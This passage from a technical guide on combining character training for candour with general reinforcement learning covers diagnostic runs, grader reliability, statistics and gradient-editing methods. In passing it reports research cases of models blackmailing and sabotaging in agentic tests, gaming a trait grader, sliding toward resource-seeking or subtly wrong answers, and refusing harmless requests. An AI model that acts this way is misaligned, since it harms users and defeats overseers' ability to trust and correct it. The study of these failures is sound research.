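Anthropic's work on blackmail shows what can be missed without a general-only run. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the harmlessness training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether it had spread from other training such as capability training, or whether the safety training had not covered such situations. They settled mainly on the third explanation, partly because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in their baseline model. But that reinforcement learning used only harmlessness environments, so the improvement is good evidence against the first explanation and has little bearing on the second. A run on the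 capability data alone would have tested the second.

### Matching by steps or by character examples

The developer can compare runs after the same number of steps to see how much worse the mixed run does for a given amount of compute. Comparing them after the same number of character examples instead shows whether the model learns less from each character prompt when general prompts share the batch.

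If every batch holds 500 prompts, the character-only run trains on 500 character prompts per step and the 5% mix trains on 25, so the mix needs 20 times as many steps to cover the same number. For 50,000 character prompts, that means 2,000 steps instead of 100. If both runs took 2,000 steps, the character-only run would train on a million character prompts, and the mix would look worse even if the general data did no harm.

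Matching by examples also means the character-only run takes little compute. That run should still continue until the trait levels off, because the developer needs to know the highest level the trait can reach.

A mixed run can progress more slowly than a character-only run on the same number of character examples, even without conflict. If the software rescales every step and the general gradient is five times longer, the mixed run needs about 95 steps, not 20, to match one character-only step, as calculated earlier. It would be far behind after 50,000 character prompts, but its trait score would still be rising. A gap at equal examples therefore suggests blocking only if the mixed run has levelled off. The learning rate should stay constant in these runs, because a rate that decays to zero flattens every curve.

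### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Most likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The mix trails the character-only run at equal steps but catches up at equal character examples. | Dilution | Raise the share. Plotted against character examples, the curves should nearly coincide. |
| The mix levels off below the character-only run, and more examples at the same share don't help. | Blocking | See whether the final level rises at the larger shares. |
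| The trait rises, then falls as training continues. | Reversal | Continue from the highest point on general data alone. The trait should fall at least as fast. |
| The trait improves when trained alone but stays flat from the start in the mix. | Signal loss | Count the groups whose replies differ in the trait. |
| The trait doesn't improve even when trained alone. | The trait grader or the sampling | Check grades by hand and look for candid replies among the samples. |
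| The trait improves on character prompts but not inside general tasks. | Context-limited learning | Test the character-only model on the same general tasks. |

A rise and fall may also occur because the model has found replies that score well with the trait grader without naming the flaw. The training reward then keeps climbing while candour on an independent test falls. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed reinforcement learning runs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In a true reversal, the trait reward on the character prompts should fall as well. A short retraining on character prompts can then show whether the model has lost the trait or only stopped displaying it, as retraining did for mathematics in the experiments by Ding and colleagues.

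### An invented set of scores

The scores in this table are invented. Each is the percentage of new bad plans in which the model names the flaw, and the starting model scores 20%.

| Run | Steps needed for 50,000 character prompts | After 25,000 character prompts | After 50,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character only | 100 | 55 | 74 | 82 |
| 5% mix | 2,000 | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| 10% mix | 1,000 | 39 | 46 | 47 |
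| 20% mix | 500 | 47 | 60 | 62 |

After 2,000 steps, the general-only run scores 12% and the swapped-reward run 13%.

The 5% mix reaches 35% where the character-only run reaches 74%, and another 50,000 prompts don't raise that figure. Simple dilution would leave the four rows nearly identical, because each column gives every run the same number of character prompts. Signal loss can't explain the gap either, because when a model is candid 35% of the time, almost every group of 16 replies contains both candid and uncandid ones.

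A likely reason is that general training erodes candour, which falls to 12% in the general-only run. Candour ends at almost the same level in the swapped-reward run, which suggests that the character prompts do little for it unless the trait grader scores the responses.

The final level rises to 47% and 62% at the larger shares, as expected if the two objectives pull in opposite directions until they balance. This is a blocking problem for a developer who can't give character training more than 5% of the run. A developer who can give it 20% would lose a considerable amount of general training and get most of the way to the 80% target, but still miss it.

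These runs can't show whether the rewards themselves conflict or only their weight updates do. Comparing how the two graders rank the same replies, as described earlier, can help distinguish these cases. A seventh run, using the mix without the chat data, would show whether that data is the cause.

The six runs take 11,200 steps in total if the general-only and swapped-reward runs stop at 2,000, which is a little under three times the 4,000 steps of the 5% mix.

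### Testing the trait inside general tasks

All those scores come from business plans. To detect context-limited learning, the developer can plant a flaw in a general task and ask for something else. For example, the user might ask for tidier formatting in a program that stores passwords unencrypted, or a shorter version of a proof that skips a case. One grader records whether the reply mentions the flaw, and the usual checker scores the task.

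The character-only model should take the same test. If it also ignores the passwords, the character data didn't teach candour about code, and the fix is a wider range of character prompts. If it mentions them and the mixed model doesn't, general training has probably weakened the trait in that setting or kept it from developing there.

A developer needs to check a lower task score before blaming interference. Maiya and colleagues tested three personas on five standard benchmarks and found notable drops in score only for the "misalignment" persona, whose constitution asks for subtly incorrect answers. A reply could similarly lose points on a strict instruction-following test for adding a warning the user didn't request.

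Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for tests of this kind in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They trained four Qwen and Gemma models to be moderately risk-averse, using open-ended situations rather than menus of gambles with stated probabilities. They then varied the standard test one feature at a time by embedding the decision in a larger task, requiring a tool call, replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removing the menu of options.

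On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the standard format. Without a menu, the format-trained versions often reverted to their training template and bet the whole budget. But on the Gemma models, the format-trained versions did at least as well as the character-trained ones. Choosing the best of 12 character-trained versions also inflates the Qwen result.

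The character data should not include the test tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling their blackmail tests lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on a separate automated audit. Small details of a scenario can also affect how often a model misbehaves. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

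Developers should also test the trait with the model's written reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice containing a known fraction of subtly harmful answers, then measured how often the model turned down options that would expand its own resources or role. When 75% of the advice was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, it scored 1.2 points below a version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With the same weights and reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points.

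Kaplan used supervised fine-tuning on harmful data, so the numbers may not carry over to mixed RL. But a developer who tests candour only with reasoning turned on could miss a large drop in candour that users would see in a faster or cheaper mode.

### Personas that fade in an agent loop

Character training can fail to carry over to new settings even when no other objective competes with it. A 2026 test used the models that Maiya and colleagues released, covering ten of their 11 personas on all three base models. In the chat condition, each model answered 300 opening messages from users. In the agent condition, it received a long system prompt with a list of tools, then a task, and made tool calls with simulated results until it sent an email. The original classifier then predicted the persona from the chat reply or the email body.

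In chat, the fully trained models had average F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, close to the original results. On the emails, the averages were between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.09, and models that had completed only the first stage of character training scored 0.18 to 0.26, so the training still had an effect in the agent loop. The effect varied greatly between personas.

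Most of the drop came from the agent loop, and a smaller part came from the email format. A follow-up separated the two effects by having the models draft an email without the agent instructions.

These scores may exaggerate how much candour would fade. The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it could miss a persona that looks different in an email. Sarcasm and poetry are also out of place in most business emails, so a model may drop them there but still warn about a bad plan. The drop still fits the broader argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that training a chat model may not change the behaviour of an agent built on it.

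### False positives

A trait score can rise without the model becoming more candid. Part of the gain may come from refusals, which rose in OpenAI's 5% run, or from hedging that a careless grader accepts. The developer should count refusals separately and test the model on sound plans as well as bad ones.

Suppose a model criticises 20% of bad plans and 2% of good ones before training, and 80% and 62% afterwards. The gap is 18 points both times, so the model has become more critical but no better at telling bad plans from good ones. Dhoot and colleagues caught a similar problem by including gambles that a moderately risk-averse agent should accept. Their Gemma-4-31B model was too cautious on every item that tested how well it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

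Refusals of harmless requests and failures to refuse harmful ones both need to be measured on independent test sets. In *C-Instrument* (2026), reinforcement learning cut refusals of harmless requests from 22.4% to 12.8% on one test. The project's main scoreboard showed almost no change in failures to refuse harmful requests, but on two independent test sets these failures rose in every category.

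A trait grader may also reward a blunt tone rather than the warning. The developer can check this by rewriting some replies to be harsh but miss the flaw, and others to be warm but name it. The grader should pass only the warm ones.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots. This is reasonable for an outside judge but unlikely to hold for the grader that supplied the training reward, because training favours the replies that this grader overrates. The final scores should therefore come from a different model with a different rubric. Kaplan used one model to sort replies into categories and another, from a different family, to grade them from 1 to 7.

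The remaining problem is that scores vary by chance. Kaplan had every model answer the same 30 questions twice, in six wordings each. A model's two scores typically differed by about 3 points, although the model had not changed. Most of this variation came from the models rather than the scorer, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better scorer. Verma describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

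Repeating the training adds more variation, because a different random seed changes details such as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports about twice as much variance from training as from sampling the test across its repeated runs, so an error bar covering both would be about 1.7 times as wide as one for sampling alone. The amount differs between setups. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs of a model that locates items on a screen differed by at most 0.9 points on any of three tests.

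The usual formula for detecting a real difference 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

runs of each kind, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and d the difference in scores. If s is 5 points, a 5-point difference needs about 16 runs of each kind, and a 2-point difference nearly 100. In the invented example, two or three seeds would be enough to confirm the 39-point gap between the character-only run and the 5% mix. The one-point gap between the general-only and swapped-reward runs means nothing.

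Dilution is harder to establish than blocking because the developer has to show that two runs perform equally after the same number of character examples. A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was too small. Kaplan therefore suggests reporting the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the interval for the mixed run's score minus the character-only run's score is −6 to +2 points, the developer can rule out a shortfall of more than 6 points, but not one of 5.

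### Side effects on traits nobody trained

The comparison runs may also change traits that no reward targets. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a paper listed at ICML 2026, measures such changes by scoring each of the 11 Qwen personas from Maiya and colleagues on all 11 constitutions, including the ten it wasn't trained on.

They used the method from *EigenBench* (2025), in which models answer the same dilemma and other models judge which of two answers fits a constitution better, without knowing which model wrote it. The software converts these judgements into Elo scores, named after the chess ratings. A lead of 156 points means the underlying score is about 2.5 times as high.

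Training on a constitution raised the score for that constitution by 156 points on average. The gain was largest for sycophancy, at 241 points, and smallest for "goodness", at 15. Goodness appears to be another name for the candid "flourishing" persona. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even "loving", lowered the goodness score.

The researchers suggest that the original Qwen model was already so well trained to be good that almost any further training would make it less so. If so, candour could decline in a mixed run while every trained objective improves.

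The most surprising side effect came from training on sarcasm, which raised the model's score on the misalignment constitution by 140 points over the original model, more than the 115 points from training on misalignment itself. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the prompt instead of training on it. Prompting a model to be candid is therefore not a safe way to predict the side effects of training it to be candid.

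The results come from one base model, and none of the personas came from mixed RL. All 200 test scenarios were moral dilemmas about AI, which are poorly suited to testing traits such as poeticism. The researchers also warn that misaligned models may be unreliable judges of misalignment.

A developer can make a smaller version of this table by scoring the six comparison runs on a few untrained traits. A change that appears in the mix but not in the general-only or swapped-reward run probably comes from the trait reward. Training on an unrelated trait would show whether character training in general has the same effect. Dhoot and colleagues used such controls and found that both Qwen models became less decisive in their preferences after risk-aversion training, but no more so than after training on the control constitutions. They also found a stronger preference for immediate rewards in all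 four models.

Each trait needs its own score. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan found clear changes in self-interest and acceptance of oversight, but no change in the overall score across seven dimensions.

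## Altering the gradients to reduce conflict

If the comparison runs point to blocking or reversal, the developer can try editing the task gradients before adding them together, so that general training no longer pushes against the trait. Researchers dispute whether the published methods achieve anything that better-chosen weights would not. For a trait such as candour, the standard method also removes part of the change the developer wants.

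### Removing the conflicting part

Yu and colleagues named their method PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each step, the software does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient for every task.
2. It takes the inner product of each pair of gradients. If the result is zero or positive, it leaves both unchanged.
3. If the result is negative, it subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other. Gradient gᵢ becomes gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.
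4. With more than two tasks, it repeats this against each of the others in random order.
5. It adds up the edited gradients and passes the sum to the optimiser.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a character gradient of (1, 0) and a general gradient of (−1, 2). The cosine between the gradients is −0.45. With shares of 5% and 95%, they contribute (0.05, 0) and (−0.95, 1.9) to the update. The last two columns give each objective's progress per unit of learning rate. A step on one objective's gradient alone would give progress of 1 for the trait or 5 for the general objective.

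| Method | Character part | General part | Sum | Trait | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.05, 0) | (−0.95, 1.9) | (−0.90, 1.90) | −0.90 | +4.70 |
| PCGrad | (0.04, 0.02) | (0, 1.9) | (0.04, 1.92) | +0.04 | +3.80 |

Projection turns a large loss of candour into a tiny gain and reduces general progress by about a fifth. With two tasks, the trait's progress after projection is w_c‖g_c‖²(1 − ρ²), which here is 5% × 0.8 = 4% of a specialist step. Projection therefore keeps the trait from being reversed, but its progress is still diluted, and the model needs 25 such steps to match one specialist step. Projection has no effect if the gradients are perpendicular, and the updates for different skills were nearly perpendicular in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

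The estimate of the character gradient is also rough when only a small share of prompts are character prompts. If 10% of the estimate's squared length is signal and the rest is noise unrelated to the general gradient, projection removes only about 10% of the real conflict, because most of the direction it protects is noise. In the example, the trait would still fall by about 0.8. Adam's rescaling can also turn a small gain back into a loss, as in the earlier example.

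Yu and colleagues prove that, with two tasks, convex losses and a small enough learning rate, PCGrad either reaches the lowest combined loss or stalls where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. It stalls there because projection reduces both gradients to zero. They expect noise between batches to make such stalls rare.

The proof that one projected step lowers the combined loss at least as much as a plain step requires the three conditions for harmful conflict described earlier and a learning rate of at least 2/L, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient can change. A plain step of that size already overshoots in a direction of high curvature. Reinforcement learning on language models probably uses much shorter steps, for which the plain sum of the gradients lowers the weighted loss faster than projection does (by 4.42 against 3.61 in the example). If projection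 helps a language model, it more likely does so by shifting the balance between the objectives.

### Projection within each module

Modular gradient surgery, which Cai and colleagues introduced in February 2026, applies the same projection separately to each module, such as the attention or MLP block of one layer. The result can differ from whole-model projection because the gradients can conflict in one module but not in another. Suppose general data changes the trait by −3 through one module and +4 through another. The total is +1, so whole-model projection changes neither gradient, whereas modular projection removes the −3 and keeps the +4. If the values were −4 and +3, whole-model projection would bring the total to 0, while modular projection would leave it at +3.

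The table shows their results after training on equal amounts of mathematics and chat. The average covers 11 benchmarks, including some for knowledge and logic.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain mix | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama, whole-model projection | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama, modular projection | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 30.2 |
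| Qwen, plain mix | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, whole-model projection | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, modular projection | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 44.9 |

Modular projection raised the average by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Whole-model projection raised it by 4.2 and 3.8, and the differences between the two methods are small enough to be chance.

About two-thirds of the improvement in Qwen's average score comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The plain mix may have done unusually badly there. With instruction-following data added, the plain mix reached 49.3 on chat without any projection. In this three-domain experiment, Qwen averaged 44.6 with the plain mix, 43.0 with whole-model projection and 45.0 with modular projection.

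On Llama, the advantage held up better. The three-domain averages were 27.3, 30.3 and 32.6, and modular projection raised instruction following from 25.4 to 30.0. In the comparison of OSOL with other methods, described earlier, modular surgery also beat plain GRPO, by 2.6 points.

Cai and colleagues suggest that whole-model projection is too conservative, since a conflict in one unimportant module can change the update to the whole model. They also found that leaving the normalisation layers out of the gradient surgery sharply lowered performance in both mathematics and chat, even though these layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, hold the fewest parameters. A developer who edits gradients only in the large attention and MLP blocks could therefore lose much of the benefit.

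The projections took about 163 seconds in a run of roughly 30 hours. The software also has to store a separate gradient for every task, but parallel training spreads these gradients across GPUs.

### Methods for helpfulness and harmlessness

Two other methods target objectives closer to character. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, from July 2025, builds on an older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent (MGDA). MGDA finds the shortest possible weighted average of the task gradients. Unless that average is zero, moving along it improves every objective. In the two-weight example, the shortest average is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (−1, 2) = (0.5, 0.5), which improves both objectives by 0.5.

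Equal progress isn't always desirable, because one objective may have much more left to learn. The 2025 method therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before finding the shortest average. Dividing by the length makes progress proportional to the gradients' original lengths. In the example, progress is 0.28 for the trait and 0.62 for the general objective.

The researchers trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, scoring each reply with both a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. To save memory, they computed the gradients only for the last layer.

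| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| Gradients divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| Gradients divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Dividing by the length kept the helpfulness that MGDA achieved and raised harmlessness by two points. The scores come from the same reward models that supplied the training rewards, so they could overstate the improvement, but ratings by GPT-4o also favoured this version.

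Both algorithms could handle a rare trait badly. If the replies within each group are equally candid, the character gradient is zero. The shortest average of the gradients is then also zero, so MGDA stops general training too. If the character gradient is tiny but not zero, dividing by its length magnifies the trait grader's noise.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train models on pairs of better and worse replies instead of using reinforcement learning. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise improve least. The correction's length is a fraction c of the weighted sum's length. The correction doesn't guarantee that the trait improves. In the two-weight example with c = 0.4, it points along the character gradient and reduces the trait's fall from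 0.90 to 0.06.

RACO also clips the correction so that no objective's weight in it exceeds the weight the developer originally assigned. Clipping changes nothing in the example, because the correction contains only the character gradient and the software restores its length. When the correction contains both objectives, clipping reduces the low-weight objective's part. That makes sense if the weights express what the developer wants. But a 5% character share often reflects how much data the developer has, and in that case clipping could work against the trait.

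In one test, Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. The two goals favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the training pairs. With 80% of the weight on quality, every method improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise.

They also trained four Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A judge model that prioritized harmlessness compared RACO's replies with those of two other methods. RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, and 47% to 71% with equal weights. With 20% on helpfulness, its lowest win rate was 43%. The published percentages all fit a test of 166 comparisons, so a result within about eight points of 50% could be due to chance. RACO's advantage was clearest when harmlessness had the least weight, which is encouraging for training a trait with a low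 weight.

### Can a weighted sum do as well?

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the task weights at every step. In the two-weight example, its update equals 20 times the character contribution plus 1.01 times the general one. Raising the character weight from 0.05 to 1.00 and the general weight from 0.95 to 0.96 would give the same step. If the best weights stay roughly constant during training, a fixed weighted sum should therefore work about as well as PCGrad.

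Experiments by Kurin and colleagues support this. On image tasks and simulated robot tasks, no special optimiser consistently beat an equal-weight sum once they had added standard regularisation and stabilised training. The robot experiments used reinforcement learning, where Yu and colleagues had reported gains of more than 30 percentage points. Kurin and colleagues attribute the weak baseline in that earlier work to a lack of reward normalisation. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours to train, while PCGrad took more than a week.

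Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested tuned task weights instead of equal ones. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%. PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods reached the same trade-off curve as these plain mixtures. In most runs, the weights implied by those methods barely changed during training.

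The French-Romanian pairing is the most relevant to a small character objective, since French had 67 times as many examples. Plain mixing at a ratio of about 30 to 70 worked best for both languages. The special methods ended up near equal weights and did noticeably worse on new text.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that a weighted sum can nevertheless miss some good compromises. Suppose training could produce three models, with the following invented scores:

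| Model | Candour | General skills |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 90 |
| C | 68 | 68 |

No other model beats C on both measures, but C never has the highest weighted average. Its average is 68 under any weighting, while the better of A and B always averages at least 70.

The proof covers linear networks that are too narrow to fit every task. If the network is wide enough to fit them all, any weighting leads to the best solution for every task. In a test with three robot-arm tasks, Hu and colleagues tried 100,000 random weightings, and most of the solutions favoured one or two tasks. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings produced.

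It is unclear which case applies to a language model learning candour. A model with billions of weights surely has room for both candour and mathematics. But if the helpfulness and trait rewards favour different replies to the same prompt, extra capacity doesn't remove the trade-off.

Gama and Grassi (2025) largely reconcile the earlier findings in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*. They compared equal weights with 15 other methods on a simple image problem, then tested the most promising on street scenes and molecules. The specialized methods clearly outperformed equal weights when the tasks interfered strongly. PCGrad barely beat equal weights on the image problem, so they did not test it on the others.

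They then trained new models using the final weights from a special method, keeping those weights fixed throughout. The table shows the average change relative to training each task alone.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a special method | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

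Fixed weights recovered most or nearly all of the advantage but were less reliable. On the molecules, weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results from about −50% to −95%. None of these tests involved language models or reinforcement learning, but they suggest that projection could be useful even if it offers no lasting advantage. A developer could run PCGrad briefly, record the weights it implies, and use their average as a starting point for an ordinary mixed run.

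### Did the language-model studies tune their weights?

Cai and colleagues measured the gains from modular projection against an equal mix of mathematics and chat. They also tried plain mixes with 10% and 90% mathematics, but these ratios are too far apart to locate the best one. Every run used the same learning rate. A baseline that normalised the advantages within each domain averaged 41.9 on Qwen. This was 1.5 points above the plain mix, a third of the gain from modular projection. Better weights might close more of the gap.

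Chen and colleagues made a stronger comparison by training both RACO and a plain weighted sum at five weights. RACO had the better trade-off curve on the summary tasks. However, they also tuned c for each group of models, settling on values from 0.4 to 0.8, and the correction can lengthen a step by a factor of up to 1 + c, so the plain sum might have done better with a higher learning rate. Adam would cancel a constant increase in step length, but not one that varies during training.

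RACO's convergence proof also weakens the case that it differs fundamentally from ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. The proof shows that RACO can settle only at points where the gradient of that loss is zero, and ordinary gradient descent would stop at the same points. Any advantage must come from how quickly RACO reaches one of these points, or from which one it reaches.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* compares a version of its method against weighted rewards at four settings. The version did better at the two balanced settings and slightly worse at the two extreme ones. But it only rescales the gradients to equal length and adds them with fixed weights, which doesn't remove conflict. Its success is therefore evidence for correcting the scale, which reward normalisation does in a similar way.

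Repeating each run with several random seeds wouldn't be enough to compare the methods. When Xin and colleagues simulated tuning with only three learning rates, each ten times the last, the choice of starting rate alone caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the seed. A fair test for character training would give the plain mix and the projection method the same number of runs, and use the plain mix's runs to try different character weights and learning rates.

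### When the trait should override approval

PCGrad protects both gradients equally. This is reasonable for French and Chinese, since the developer wants neither language to get worse. It is less reasonable for candour if the helpfulness model favours flattery. The developer wants the model to tell users things they would rather not hear, so some conflict with user approval is intended.

The four replies to the flawed business plan show how much projection can remove. The table assumes that both graders score every reply, that both rewards have the same scale, and that the replies correspond to perpendicular vectors of equal length in weight space.

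| Reply to the flawed plan | Candour advantage | After projection | Helpfulness advantage | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | −0.87 | +0.15 | +1.05 | +0.21 |
| Praise with small tips | −0.87 | −0.25 | +0.63 | −0.21 |
| Names the flaw, offers a fix | +0.87 | +0.25 | −0.63 | +0.21 |
| Names the flaw bluntly | +0.87 | −0.15 | −1.05 | −0.21 |

The two gradients have a cosine of −0.97, so projection leaves the character gradient with 6% of its effect on candour. The remaining gradient rewards warm praise and penalises the blunt warning. PCGrad adds the two projected gradients, so training would make both the warm praise and the constructive warning more common.

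One-sided projection is a simple alternative that edits the helpfulness gradient and leaves the character gradient alone. Helpfulness then affects only the choice between equally candid replies. It still favours the warning with a fix over the blunt one, but no longer favours praise over warnings. Adding the original candour column to the projected helpfulness column gives −0.66 and −1.08 for the two flattering replies, and +1.08 and +0.66 for the two candid ones.

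In the earlier example with two weights, one-sided projection would raise the trait by 0.05 instead of 0.04 and lower general progress from 3.80 to 3.75. The difference is small because the conflict is moderate. When the gradients are nearly opposite, one-sided projection can remove almost all of the general gradient. The developer should therefore apply it only to data that conflicts with the trait, such as chat scored for approval, and not to mathematics or code. The developer also needs to estimate the character gradient from enough prompts, or the projection will mostly protect noise.

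*CARE-RL* and *SAVeR²* both treat objectives unequally. *CARE-RL* protects what the model learned in an earlier training stage. *SAVeR²* protects reasoning during safety training, which is the reverse of what is needed to protect candour. No one appears to have tested one-sided projection on a character trait in a mixed reinforcement learning run.

If the rewards themselves conflict, it is usually easier to make the helpfulness score conditional on passing the trait grader, as suggested earlier, than to edit gradients. Projection is more useful when both graders give high scores to the same replies but the resulting updates still interfere.

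### Setting a minimum trait score

A developer who mainly wants to guarantee a certain level of candour can make that level a constraint. Training then maximises the general reward subject to a minimum trait score. A common approach adjusts the trait's weight λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(target − current score)),

where κ sets how quickly the weight changes. Suppose the target is 0.8, the model scores 0.35 and κ is 0.1. The weight then rises by 0.045 at each update. If it starts at 0.25, as in the first section's table, it passes the critical value of 0.4 after four updates, provided the score has not changed much. Training then makes candid replies more common instead of rarer. Once the model exceeds the target, the weight falls, which also reduces the incentive to exploit flaws in the trait grader.

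*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* reports results for Safe RLHF, a constrained method that maximises helpfulness while trying to keep a harm score below a limit. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness hardly changed, from 1.78 to 1.83, and the share of harmless replies fell from 69% to 68%. The researchers suspect that the starting model already nearly met the limit, so the weight on harmlessness dropped quickly.

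The average harm score was within the safe limit from the start, even though nearly a third of the replies were harmful. A model could likewise meet a minimum average score for candour while often failing to mention the flaw. The developer should instead set a minimum for the proportion of flawed plans, proofs and programs in which the model points out the problem. Each domain should have its own minimum, so that a high score on business plans can't make up for failing to point out faulty code.

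A constraint can't teach the model to give candid replies if it never samples any. The constraint's weight, λ, would keep rising without producing a useful update and would eventually amplify the grader's mistakes, so it needs an upper limit. Under standard GRPO with separate character prompts, λ must multiply the advantages rather than the rewards.

Adjusting λ also has the same limitation as any weighted sum. In the example with models A, B and C, a minimum candour score of 60 makes C the best choice. But the software still maximises a weighted sum at each moment, so training could swing between A and B as the weight rises and falls, and never settle on C. If the trait score keeps swinging, the developer can lower κ. If that doesn't help, they can save several checkpoints and, from those that meet the minimum on new prompts, choose the one with the best general skills.
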